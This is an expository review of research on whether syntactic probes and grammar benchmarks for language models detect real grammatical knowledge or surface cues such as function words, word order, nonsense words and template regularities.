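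This control is harder to apply to a grammar test. "The chef with the knives chops the onion" has four function words and four content words, so deleting as many content words as function words would leave no subject or verb to test. Researchers would have to use longer sentences and delete adjectives, adverbs and other words outside the grammatical link they are testing. If removing function words still lowered the score more, that would show that they matter more for the test than those other words, but not that the model uses them as a shortcut.

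### Keeping only the cues

Researchers can also do the reverse and keep only the cues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual procedure, which is to reduce the training and test examples to one part of the input, then train and test a new classifier on that part. For a grammatical-role test, the input might be only each noun's position and the function words around it, without any vectors from the language model.

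Suppose a test has 100 sentences and two equally common labels. The full probe gets 90 right and the cue-only classifier gets 84 (these numbers and those in the next table are invented). Guessing would get 50 right, so the probe scores 40 points above chance and the cue-only classifier scores 34. The cues alone are enough for 34 of the 40 points, or 85%.

The cue-only classifier is a separate classifier with different input, and its score shows only how many points the cues could yield. The probe may have reached the same answers in another way, so the scores don't establish that it got 34 points from the cues and 6 from grammar.

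Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, use a simple formula to look behind such a gap:

probe's accuracy − cue-only accuracy = G − L

G is the share of examples that only the probe gets right, and L is the share that only the cue-only classifier gets right. Very different probes can have the same gap:

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 84 sentences where the cues work | 84 | 75 |
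| Correct among the 16 sentences where the cues fail | 6 | 15 |
| Total correct | 90 | 90 |
| G − L | 6 − 0 | 15 − 9 |

Probe A gets only 38% right where the cues fail, which is below chance, so it probably follows the cues most of the time. Probe B is about as accurate where the cues fail (94%) as where they work (89%), so its errors seem to have little to do with them. With only 16 sentences, these percentages would be very uncertain, so a real test would need many more sentences.

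Such differences also occur in real data. Xu and Gao study tests in which a model has to find the step where an AI agent went wrong. On one test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that saw only one step at a time each got 82 of 163 cases right, but both were right on only 36.

Conditional probing, which gives both probes in a comparison the baseline information, also measures what information is available rather than what a particular probe has used.

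A low cue-only score doesn't prove that the data are free of cues. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on only the second sentence of each SNLI pair, and it reached 70.1% accuracy. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised accuracy to 74.6%, although that noun would seem useless to a person. Some cues may also work only in combination. A classifier given both word positions and function words could locate the noun needed for the rule "agree with the noun before *que*", but a classifier given only one of them could not.

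### Making the cue and the right answer disagree

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model follows the cues in SNLI when they point to the wrong label. RoBERTa got 70% right from the second sentence alone and 91% from both. With three labels, guessing gives about 33%, so the second sentence was enough for 37 of the 58 points above chance. Srikanth and Rudinger then edited the first sentence in 300 pairs to change the correct label, leaving the second sentence and any cue in it unchanged.

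RoBERTa, trained on both sentences, got 73% of the edited pairs right, whereas a model that only counted words and short phrases got 16% right. RoBERTa could therefore usually override the cue, even though the cue alone could have produced most of its original score. But when the edit changed the answer from "leaves it open" to "implies", RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time.

Xu and Gao found that only some models used a cue in the same dataset. Because of how the creators had inserted errors into records of an agent playing a text game, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step in 310 of 311 records, so picking the last step with reasoning was almost always correct. GPT-4.1 and two other general models did not follow this cue and were right less than 60% of the time. When Xu and Gao added a neutral sentence to each later step, so that reasoning continued to the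 end, only 1 of these models' 536 correct answers moved to the last step. Smaller models fine-tuned on this data scored at least 99.7%, but they lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers filled the later steps with relevant reasoning.

In a function-word study, the corresponding test would keep *qu'* visible and use sentences like "les propositions de la fédération qu'il a faites". Minimal pairs do not necessarily contain such conflicts, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot fully rule out surface cues.

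The table lists the main patterns of results:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The score falls when function words are missing at test time | The output depends on these words | Whether the cause is grammar, a shortcut, unfamiliar input, ambiguity or lost meaning |
| Deleting as many content words lowers it equally | The drop may be general disruption | Whether function words also have a role of their own |
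| The score recovers after retraining on altered text | Unfamiliar input caused much of the drop | Whether the retrained model relies on other cues |
| The score stays low after retraining | The model could not replace the missing information | Whether the original model used that information for grammar or for a shortcut |
| Deletion lowers the score but masking does not | Position or unfamiliar word sequences matter | Which of the two matters, unless the model has trained on both kinds of text |
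| The score does not change | The test can be passed without function words | Whether word order, word meaning or grammar supplies the answer |
| A cue-only classifier scores almost as high as the probe | Cues are enough for most of the score | Whether the probe uses them |
| A cue-only classifier scores near chance | These cues do not work well alone | Whether other cues or combinations do |
| The probe follows the cue where cue and grammar disagree | The probe uses this shortcut | Whether the language model uses it too |
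| The probe follows the grammar where they disagree | The probe does not depend on this shortcut alone | Whether it uses a different shortcut |

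## What do nonsense words, swapped nouns and shuffled order show?

Researchers have tested surface cues other than function words by replacing content words with nonsense words, swapping a sentence's subject and object, and training language models on sentences with scrambled word order. All three methods usually leave the function words in the test sentences.

### Nonsense words

"The blick with the dorfs mabs the frint" means nothing, but an English speaker can still tell that the blick is doing the mabbing. Linguists call such sentences Jabberwocky, after Lewis Carroll's poem. A tree probe that relied only on grammar should do as well on them as on ordinary text.

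Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell tested this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021). They took plausible invented words from an existing database, added regular English endings, and substituted them for words of the same grammatical form in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank. For example, "I enjoyed your presentations very much" became "I povicated your briticists very much", which has the same correct syntax tree.

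Two probes were trained on ordinary sentences, using vectors from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The structural probe's score was the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which is 1 if the probe puts all the distances in the right order. The perceptron probe uses the same distance formula, but its training adjusts the weights until the minimum spanning tree matches the correct tree. Its score was the percentage of the correct tree's links that it found.

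With the perceptron probe, the three models lost 15.4 percentage points on average. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that combined context-free word vectors with BERT's position vectors. With the structural probe, the models lost much of their lead over a "majority tree", a baseline that, for each sentence length, links the positions most often linked in the training data.

| Lead over the majority tree (rank correlation) | Ordinary words | Invented words |
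|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 |

The majority tree ignores the words, so its score is the same in both columns. BERT's correlation therefore fell by 0.041 and RoBERTa's by 0.057. These drops are small, but they erased 53% of BERT's lead over the majority tree and 77% of RoBERTa's. GPT-2 scored 0.580 on the invented words, slightly below the 0.584 for a chain that links each word to the next.

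Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes had partly relied on meaning, since only the words differed between the two versions. For example, a probe could link "enjoyed" to "presentations" because people often enjoy presentations. Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about how much syntax the models encode, because the probes may be at fault. They argue that a fair test would also train the probes on invented words, but they had too few of these words to do so.

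Some of the drop may come from the way models process rare words rather than from lost meaning. Language models split unfamiliar words into pieces, and Maudslay and Cotterell gave the probe only the first piece's vector. If a model splits "povicated" into three pieces, the "-ed" is probably in the last one, and the first piece's vector reflects it only if attention has passed that information back to it.

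Real words in nonsensical combinations avoid this problem. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) replaced each content word with another from the treebank that appears with the same part of speech and the same types of syntactic link. It also corrected details such as "an" before a consonant. Annotators rated 78% of the resulting English sentences grammatical, compared with 36% for the older replacement method of Gulordava and colleagues, but they judged only 39 sentences from each method.

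Arps and colleagues trained a probe that also predicts the direction and type of each link. The table gives the percentage of words for which it found the correct head, using multilingual versions of BERT and GPT:

| Language | mBERT: original | mBERT: nonsense | mGPT: original | mGPT: nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1% | 55.8% | 59.5% | 46.9% |
| English | 74.2% | 70.4% | 58.9% | 53.4% |
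| French | 76.0% | 71.6% | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| German | 84.4% | 81.0% | 84.2% | 77.4% |
| Russian | 75.4% | 72.2% | 75.6% | 70.2% |

Most of each score remained, which Arps and colleagues take as a sign that the probe learns syntax independently of meaning. The drops they report are much smaller than the 15.4 points in the earlier study, but the two studies used different probes, models and measures. The replacement method may also have preserved a cue. A noun that replaces a subject must have occurred as a subject elsewhere, so a probe that has learned which nouns tend to be subjects could still use that knowledge. The probe did worse when replacements matched only the part of speech, which could be because this cue was lost or because more sentences were ungrammatical.

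A model could score perfectly on nonsense words by using a shortcut. In "The blick with the dorfs mabs the frint", each "the" still marks a noun, "with" still introduces a phrase, and "mabs" still ends like a singular verb. The word order is also unchanged, so the rule "agree with the first noun" gives the same answer as before, as the word-position rules did in the French test with random content words. BERT's remaining 20.4-point lead therefore shows that its vectors contain useful information about context, but this information could come from function words, endings and nearby words.

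Undirected trees without link types are also fairly easy to guess. Maudslay and Cotterell point out that five words can form only 5³ = 125 such trees, and some are much more common than others. If the probe must also predict the root and one of 36 types for each of the four links, there are 5 × 125 × 36⁴ possibilities, or just over a billion.

*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) also replaced the function words with invented ones. Language models handled grammars with hierarchical structure better than grammars whose rules depend on linear position. With invented words, this advantage shrank but remained in every model. This is better evidence against reliance on familiar function words. However, each real word always had the same invented counterpart, so the replacement for "the" was still frequent and came before nouns.

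Nonsense datasets still commonly keep the original function words. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) made a nonsense version of C4, a large collection of web text, by shuffling content words that share the same detailed grammatical tag and leaving function words and punctuation unchanged.

Some evidence on recent models comes from their own choices instead of from probes. English speakers say "the sleeping child" but avoid "the asleep child", and they extend this restriction to invented adjectives that resemble "asleep". *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models follow the restriction for familiar adjectives but not for invented ones. GPT-5.4 put the invented "asleep"-type adjectives before the noun 75% of the time, compared with 65% for other invented adjectives. A limitation noted in the paper is that the models may not have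 recognised which invented words belonged to the "asleep" type. For another pattern, using the word for a container to mean its contents, the models did extend their preference to invented words.

### Swapped nouns

In ordinary sentences, word meaning and word order usually point to the same noun as the subject. Nonsense words remove the meaning cue, while swapping the nouns makes the two cues conflict. Papadimitriou and colleagues prefer swapping partly because the words in a swapped sentence, such as "onion", "chopped" and "chef", often occur together, unlike the content words of most nonsense sentences.

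They first trained a probe on word vectors with no information about position or context, then used it to sort the nouns in ordinary sentences by whether their role was typical. If the probe labelled "chef" a subject, then "chef" counted as typical when it was a subject and untypical when it was an object. By this definition, predictions based on word identity alone are right for every typical noun and wrong for every untypical one.

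They then applied their subject-object probes to the two groups separately:

| BERT layers | Typical nouns | Untypical nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Early | High accuracy from the start | The probe mostly follows the noun's usual role |
| Middle | Still high | Accuracy rises gradually |
| Later | Still high | The probe usually finds the actual role |

Typical nouns are far more common, so average accuracy was high in every layer. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that even BERT's lowest layers represent grammatical role.

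To make sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped only nouns that matched in number, and left out pronouns and parts of compounds. Mahowald and colleagues found that people scored about 89% on ordinary sentences from the words alone. Even a probe that matched this score by relying on word identity would score 50% over each original and its swapped version. Probes on BERT's higher layers did well on both versions, and results for GPT-2 were similar.

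Some swaps were flawed. One turned a girl raising her hand into "A hand raises her girl", where "her" now modifies the wrong noun. More importantly, swapping leaves the pattern of function words unchanged, and the rule "nouns before the verb are subjects" works on both the original and swapped sentences.

To exclude a rule based on general position, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested new probes on sentences in which they had moved each word by at most two places. Nouns near the start mostly stayed near the start, but accuracy on untypical nouns fell close to chance. This is good evidence against the rule "nouns near the start are subjects", but much weaker evidence against "nouns before the verb are subjects", because even small moves can put a noun on the other side of its verb. For example, "The chef chopped the onion" can become "chopped the chef onion the". Both the verb-based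 rule and a real grammatical analysis would fail on such text.

GPT-2's results are especially easy to explain by word order. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for the first noun contains no information about the verb that follows. A probe could still label the noun correctly with the rule "a noun is a subject if no verb has come before it". Treebank sentences with several clauses require a more complicated rule, but nobody has shown how much more than the simple rule these probes learned.

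Passives separate word order from who does what. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, started from 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", in which either person could plausibly do the action. They compared each one with two variants:

- "The author was saved by the lawyer" keeps the roles but changes the structure.
- "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the structure but reverses the roles.

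Denning and colleagues measured how similar the sentences' vectors were in BERT, GPT-2 and two larger models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. The similarities followed sentence structure and did not reflect whether the roles matched, whereas similarity ratings from 117 people did reflect the roles. The researchers also found little evidence of role information in any subset of the vectors' units. However, some attention heads reliably tracked roles regardless of sentence structure.

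This result does not necessarily contradict the success of the subject-object probes, because the studies measured different things. Denning and colleagues mainly used one vector for the whole sentence, while Papadimitriou and colleagues used each noun's own vector. A sentence vector can lack information that the individual word vectors contain. Also, the grammatical subject is not always the one acting, as earlier tests of role probes on passives showed.

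### Shuffled word order

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained versions of RoBERTa with 125 million parameters on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence. In some versions, they kept chunks of two, three or four words together. They trained another model on words drawn at random from the whole collection according to their frequency, so that even words in the same sentence were unrelated.

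They then trained tree probes on ordinary sentences, using vectors from each model. They also ran agreement and minimal-pair tests without training a probe. The table gives averages over three training runs. Its probe scores are the percentage of words whose head the probe identifies correctly, and these probes can have hidden layers. Guessing would give 50% in the last two columns.

| Text used to train the model | Tree probe, web text | Tree probe, newspaper text | Agreement in Wikipedia sentences | Minimal pairs from templates |
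|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 80.4% | 87.0% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Chunks of four words shuffled | 78.0% | 85.6% | 66.9% | 70.7% |
| Chunks of three words shuffled | 77.8% | 85.9% | 64.6% | 73.8% |
| Chunks of two words shuffled | 78.2% | 84.7% | 61.3% | 74.0% |
| Single words shuffled | 69.3% | 79.4% | 59.0% | 70.7% |
| Random words | 74.2% | 80.1% | 65.4% | 50.1% |

Shuffling chunks of four words lowered the tree score on web text by only 2.4 points but agreement accuracy by 24.3 points. Shuffling single words removed more than three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing on the agreement test. The tree scores therefore failed to reflect most of a large loss in the models' ability to choose the right verb form.

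The last row is even stronger evidence against the tree probes. A model trained on random words cannot have learned anything about English sentence structure, yet a probe on its vectors found the correct head for 74.2% of the words in web text. A linear probe scored almost the same on this model (65.7%) as on the normal one (66.3%), although the runs varied a lot. The difference between linear probes was clearer on newspaper text, at 57.3% against 66.5%. Much of the score on web text must therefore come from what the probe itself learned from its 12,543 labelled training sentences, presumably using word identity and position.

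Sinha and colleagues also tried ten standard probing tasks on whole-sentence vectors. On detecting swaps of two neighbouring words, which depends on word order, the normal model scored 81.8% and the model trained on shuffled single words scored 58.4%. But the shuffled model did better at predicting the depth of the syntactic tree (40.2% against 36.0%) and whether the object was singular or plural (83.4% against 75.9%), which suggests that a task can be called syntactic without requiring much syntax.

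The agreement tests also gave mixed results. On nonsensical sentences of the kind Gulordava and colleagues introduced, the normal model averaged 68.7%, while the shuffled models averaged between 60.2% and 69.5%. Results varied so much between runs that this test provides little evidence about the effect of shuffling.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that statistics about which words occur together explain most of the success of models like RoBERTa on common language tasks. They leave open whether the tasks are too easy or whether understanding language depends less on word order than linguists have assumed. For syntactic probing, there is more support for the view that the tests are too easy, because tests that don't train a probe revealed losses that trained probes did not.

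### Word order that survived the shuffling

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, argue that the shuffled models kept some information about word order. They gave ordinary sentences to three of Sinha and colleagues' models and trained linear classifiers to predict which of two words came first. They also trained a linear regression to predict each word's position, scored by R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

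| Model | Which word comes first? (10,000 training examples) | Position of the word (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on normal order | 80.4% | 0.68 |
| Trained on shuffled single words | 71.8% | 0.60 |
| Trained on normal order, without position vectors | 50.2% | 0.03 |

Abdou and colleagues attribute this information partly to the fact that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces. If "chopping" was split into "chop" and "ping", those pieces stayed next to each other, so the model could still learn that neighbouring positions belong together.

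Short sentences also keep some of their original order by chance when shuffled. In the single-word version, no word could stay in its original position, so "the chef chops" can only become "chef chops the" or "chops the chef". Each of these preserves one original pair of neighbours. Sentence length is another cue, since some words, such as "thank", are more common in short sentences. When Abdou and colleagues trained small models on random words, the position vectors developed a pattern only if short and long sentences had different word frequencies.

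These leaks help explain how the shuffled models learned to use position, but they don't mean the models learned English word order. The probes received vectors from normal sentences, and the models add position vectors to every word. A probe can therefore learn from the treebank that English subjects come before verbs, even if the language model could not have learned it. This makes the high tree scores less surprising and less informative about the model's grammar.

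Abdou and colleagues also trained a simpler tree probe and sorted its results by the distance between linked words. The model trained on shuffled single words came closest to the normal model on links between neighbours. Its weaknesses on longer links don't show in the average, as with other tree probes. In 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues repeated their analysis of individual link types on the same shuffled model. They found none of the regularities they had seen in the normal models, such as the steep drop in accuracy with distance. Information about which words occur together is apparently not enough to produce those patterns.

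On some harder language tasks, shuffling lowered scores more than it had in the original study. In WinoGrande, a model has to choose which of two people or things a word refers to, and guessing gives 50%. The normal model scored 62.9%, while the model trained on text shuffled word by word scored 55.7%, even after further training on the task with normal word order. In a similar example, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", the reader has to know who explained the theory to whom.

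### Comparing the three tests

| Manipulation | What it removes or changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense content words | Word meaning and familiar combinations | Function words, endings and word order |
| Swapped subject and object | The usual match between a noun and its role | All the words, and the order of subject, verb and object |
| Shuffled training text | Most of what the model could learn about English word order | Words that occur together, position vectors, and normal order in the probe's own sentences |

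The conclusions conflict most clearly over word meaning. Maudslay and Cotterell found that tree probes depend on it, while Papadimitriou and colleagues found that probes on BERT's later layers can follow word order even when meaning conflicts with it. Both can be right, because a probe may still use meaning when it helps. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since finding every link in a sentence is harder than telling subjects from objects.

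The evidence on word order is similarly mixed. The swapped nouns show that order affects BERT's vectors, but the shuffled models show that a tree probe can score well even when the language model has learned little about English word order. Much of this is because meaning and order provide overlapping information, so a model that lacks one can often rely on the other.

A probe could pass all three tests by combining function words with position, for example with the rule "the noun after the first 'the' is the subject" and a few exceptions. The nonsense sentences keep both cues, the swapped sentences keep the originals' pattern of function words, and the probes on models trained on shuffled text still learn from normal sentences.

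## Do purpose-built test sentences avoid the problem?

Purpose-built test sentences remove some surface cues but add others. In ordinary text the subject usually comes early and close to its verb, so simple rules score well. Researchers therefore began to generate or edit sentences to control the word order. But sentences built on one pattern resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with grammar, and a model can pass many of these tests by using a few neighbouring words.

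### From sampled text to templates

Linzen and colleagues took their 2016 test sentences from Wikipedia and changed only the verb. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen then generated sentences from a small artificial grammar in 2018, which let them make agreement harder by adding phrases and clauses. BLiMP extended the approach to many more areas of grammar with templates, sentence patterns with slots that a program fills from a word list.

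A template such as "The [noun] with the [plural noun] [verb] the [noun]" puts an attractor in every sentence, so researchers don't have to search millions of sentences for examples. Pairing the sentences also controls for meaning. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats a sentence's probability as depending on both how likely its message is and whether it is grammatical. "The chef chop the onion" might well be more probable than a grammatical sentence about something very unusual. Comparing it with "The chef chops the onion" keeps the message almost the same, so the difference in probability mostly reflects grammar.

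### Altering one kind of function word

In *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*, Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019) altered function words in real sentences. Three tasks replaced one question word with another, swapped "the" and "a", or changed a conjunction, as in "Rooms very clean but smelled very fresh." A fourth removed the punctuation between two sentences and sometimes split them in the wrong place. In all four, a classifier had to separate natural examples from unnatural ones. Five more tasks tested whether one sentence followed from another after a change to a preposition, a quantity, a negation or a similar expression.

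Three people judged each example, and the researchers dropped any without a majority verdict. This left 3,544 examples. The table gives accuracy on some of the tasks:

| Task | Random encoder | LSTM language model | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question words | 51% | 67% | 50% | 86% |
| "The" and "a" | 59% | 72% | 52% | 86% |
| Conjunctions | 53% | 63% | 97% | 88% |
| Sentence boundaries | 51% | 71% | 90% | 82% |
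| Prepositions (inference) | 46% | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| All nine tasks | 54% | 62% | 69% | 83% |

Real sentences vary a lot, so no fixed position gives the answer, but altering them can introduce another cue. "And" is by far the most common English conjunction, so replacing conjunctions at random probably puts "but" or "or" into most of the altered sentences. A classifier could then do well by rejecting sentences with either word, which might help explain how BERT beat people on this task. Kim and colleagues instead suggest that BERT did well because its original training included judging whether two sentences belong together. The random encoder scored 53%, so the cue, if there is one, was probably hard to learn from about 400 training examples.

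Function words can also reveal a wrong sentence boundary. One wrong split leaves "is slightly parted to reveal the teeth" as a separate sentence, which a rule against starting sentences with "is" would catch.

The BERT column shows results from fine-tuned models, not probes. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on each of the four tasks with natural and unnatural examples, and used a version fine-tuned on MNLI for the five inference tasks. Most of the tasks also test meaning more than syntax, since the altered sentences are often still grammatical.

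### A positive result without syntax

Templates make sentences more alike than edited text does. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, showed how this can produce a false positive. They repeated a 2019 experiment by Grusha Prasad, Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen, who had adapted a method from psychology. People who have just read a certain sentence structure find the same structure less surprising the next time. The experiment looked for a similar effect in LSTMs:

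1. Generate seven types of sentence from templates, such as "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers" and "The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers".
2. Measure the model's average surprisal on 50 test sentences of each type.
3. Train the model a little further on 20 other sentences of one type.
4. Measure the surprisal again. The drop is the adaptation effect.

The effect was larger when the extra training and the test used the same type of sentence, although the two sets of sentences shared few content words. Prasad and colleagues took this as evidence that the LSTMs represented the syntactic structures.

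Kodner and Gupta noticed two other possible explanations. "That the" often occurs in the first type of relative clause but never in the second. The sentences also had to make sense, so the words that suited one type might resemble each other in meaning or use. Kodner and Gupta tested the first explanation with n-gram models that considered at most four words at a time. They tested the second by giving the original LSTMs scrambled sentences in step 3, then testing them on normal ones. These LSTMs had already learned from normal text, but they couldn't learn from the scrambled sentences which structure to expect.

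For six of the seven sentence types, both kinds of model adapted more to sentences of the same type. The original experiment had not specified how large the effect needed to be, so either result would have counted as a success.

The original effects were larger, though. Kodner and Gupta suggest that the LSTMs combined the two cues. Consistent with this, the n-gram models distinguished the types better after training on sentences joined by "and", while the scrambled-input LSTMs did so after training on relative clauses. But they did not test a model with both cues but no syntax, so the original LSTMs may still have used some grammar.

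### Five words at a time

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, checked BLiMP and a simpler benchmark, Zorro, which has 23 sets of sentence pairs with a small vocabulary. Zorro's creators built it for BabyBERTa, a small relative of RoBERTa that they trained on about 5 million words of speech to children.

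BLiMP has six sets on subject-verb agreement. In four of them the subject is right next to the verb, so those two words are enough to check agreement. The other two put an attractor between the subject and the verb, but the subject is always the first noun. The rule "agree with the first noun" should therefore solve all six.

On the four easy sets, a 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion tokens of news text scored only slightly below the neural models, so these sets are nearly useless for detecting syntax. On the two sets with attractors, the 5-gram model scored far below chance. A neural model that passes those two must connect words that are farther apart than the 5-gram model can handle, but it could still be using the first-noun rule.

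Vázquez Martínez and colleagues then trained two 5-gram models on the same text as BabyBERTa. One counted sequences of words, and the other counted sequences of word classes such as "noun" and "verb". They also wrote simple rules by hand. The average scores were:

| Benchmark | BabyBERTa | 5-gram, words | 5-gram, word classes | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro | 78.9% | 63.4% | 57.6% | 94.0% |
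| BLiMP | 60.7% | 50.7% | 37.9% | 84.4% |

At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 sets and on about a third of BLiMP's. The exact BLiMP count is unclear because the text gives 21 of 67 sets, the summary table gives 23, and the detailed results show 22 wins but list only 65 sets.

A 5-gram model can beat BabyBERTa and still score poorly, because BabyBERTa does badly on many BLiMP sets. In 10 of the 22 wins, the better 5-gram model scored above 80%, so local cues are clearly enough to get most of those pairs right. In another nine it scored below 60%, and four of those scores were below chance. One of the sets with a perfect 5-gram score contrasts sentences like "The chef said that he sings" and "The chef said that himself sings". A 5-gram model can pick the right sentence just because "that himself" is a very rare sequence.

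Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also counted a pair as correct if either 5-gram model got it right, which gave 83.4% on Zorro and 68.3% on BLiMP. They admit that this comparison is unfair to BabyBERTa. Two models guessing independently at random would score 75% by the same method, so these figures add little.

They conclude that Zorro is the weaker benchmark. Part of their argument relies on an error in the text, which gives BabyBERTa's Zorro score, 78.91%, as the 5-gram model's. But the word-based 5-gram model did score almost 13 points higher on Zorro than on BLiMP, so the conclusion may still be right. Zorro's simpler vocabulary probably explains some of that difference.

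### Rules written for each set

The hand-written rules scored 100% on 14 sets in each benchmark. Many rely on a single function word or on sentence length:

| Set | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zorro: moving a question word out of an adverbial clause | Choose the sentence whose third-last word is "the" | 100% |
| Zorro: comparisons of quantity | Choose the sentence with "more" or "fewer" | 100% |
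| Zorro: agreement across a prepositional phrase | The second word should end in "-s" only if the third-last word is "are", "were" or "do" | 98.4% |
| BLiMP: "he" or "himself" after "that" | Choose the shorter sentence | 100% |

These results show that the templates contain cues, but not that language models use them. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues looked at the test sentences when they wrote the rules. A pretrained language model doesn't train on the sets, so it can't learn from them that the shorter sentence is correct in one set and the longer one in another. Some of the rules also contradict each other. In four BLiMP sets the correct sentence is the one without a word like "what", and in two others it is the one with such a word.

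Template regularities are a much greater danger for trained probes, because a probe can easily learn that the third-last word gives the answer if its training and test sentences come from the same template.

"Agree with the first noun" is a more plausible shortcut for a finished model, because it works in many ordinary sentences as well as in all six BLiMP agreement sets. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues did not test this rule. Their rules for the two sets with attractors, based on sentence length and words ending in "-s", scored below 56%.

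### Examples from linguists

As an alternative, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend a dataset of 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a textbook, with eight hand-written versions of each. These sentences cover more structures and avoid the odd meanings that templates produce, such as BLiMP's "Sam ran around some glaciers." But a trigram model, which sees only three words at a time, did about as well on them as BabyBERTa. Its score used a correction for word frequency and length:

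SLOR = (log p(sentence) − Σ log p(word)) / number of words

where p(word) is how often each word occurs by itself. Better sentences alone clearly don't remove the need for a simple baseline.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* criticises this experiment because its sentence pairs are not closely matched, so differences in meaning can hide a model's knowledge of grammar. For example, the dataset includes "Melissa seems that is happy" and "It seems that Melissa is happy", which differ in both wording and order.

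### Where n-gram models fail

Larger neural models do much better than n-gram models. In the original BLiMP tests, Warstadt and colleagues found that GPT-2 had the highest overall score and the 5-gram model had the lowest, doing poorly in every area of grammar. They concluded that local word combinations were probably not enough to solve the benchmark. GPT-2 and the 5-gram model were trained on different data, but in Yang and colleagues' function-word experiments, a transformer also beat a 5-gram model trained on the same text.

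Two BLiMP sets about "ever" show how a small change in design can remove a cue. "Ever" usually needs a negative word such as "not" in the right part of the sentence. In one set, only the grammatical sentence contains "not". The word-based 5-gram model from the BabyBERTa comparison scored 100% on this set, and BabyBERTa scored 73.8%. In the other set, both sentences contain "not", but the ungrammatical one has it inside a relative clause, where it doesn't permit "ever". The 5-gram model fell to 40% on this set, while BabyBERTa scored 81.9%.

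Test sets with attractors can also reveal that a neural model relies on a shortcut. BabyBERTa scored 29.0% and 35.6% on the two agreement sets of this kind, close to the 5-gram model's 26.2% and 28.3%. Both models must usually have matched the verb to the wrong noun.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks deal with some of these problems. MultiBLiMP has more than 128,000 agreement pairs in 101 languages, all made from treebank sentences. A program finds a subject and its verb, changes the form of one of them, and checks that the new form is ungrammatical in that language. In Dutch, 98.9% of plural subjects before the verb have a plural verb, so a singular verb is an error. In Turkish the figure is 16.1%, so the same change would often produce a grammatical sentence.

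This procedure balances features such as number and person but does not move the nouns, so word-position rules should work about as well as they do on ordinary text. Scores are already high. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that models with only 125 million parameters average 95.8% on the European languages, and *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) includes subject-verb agreement only as a control because current models handle it well.

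Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMPPI*, measured how much local cues matter. They made 12,866 pairs in 33 languages from real sentences with words like "anymore", such as "She does not drink milk anymore" and "She drinks milk anymore". They then separated the pairs that a 5-gram model got right from those it got wrong:

| Model | 5-gram model right | 5-gram model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish (small models, one per language) | 93.5% | 73.6% |
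| Gemma 3 1B | 92.5% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.9% | 96.1% |

The gap was much smaller for the best models, so they must use more than short word sequences. The weaker models did not necessarily rely on such sequences, because pairs that a 5-gram model gets wrong may be harder for other reasons or contain more mistakes. Native speakers checked a sample during construction, and in 9.6% of their judgments they said the pair lacked the intended contrast. The researchers then corrected or removed such pairs.

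Even a score of 96.1% doesn't rule out that a model is using a simple function-word rule. Most of the ungrammatical sentences lack the negative word, so a model could often succeed by checking for one anywhere in the sentence. Güven and colleagues want n-gram baselines to become standard, but n-gram models can't test for this rule, or for "agree with the first noun", when the relevant words are far apart, so such rules need separate baselines.

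Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, returned to templates to test rules that children learn from very few examples. They compared models trained on 100 million words of speech and simple texts with the public GPT-2, which learned from far more text:

| Type of rule | 5-gram model | Small transformer | Public GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
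| Where a question word can move from | 63.9% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Which auxiliary moves in a question | 57.5% | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| What "himself" and "herself" refer to | 43.4% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 73.6% | 92.1% | 43.6% |

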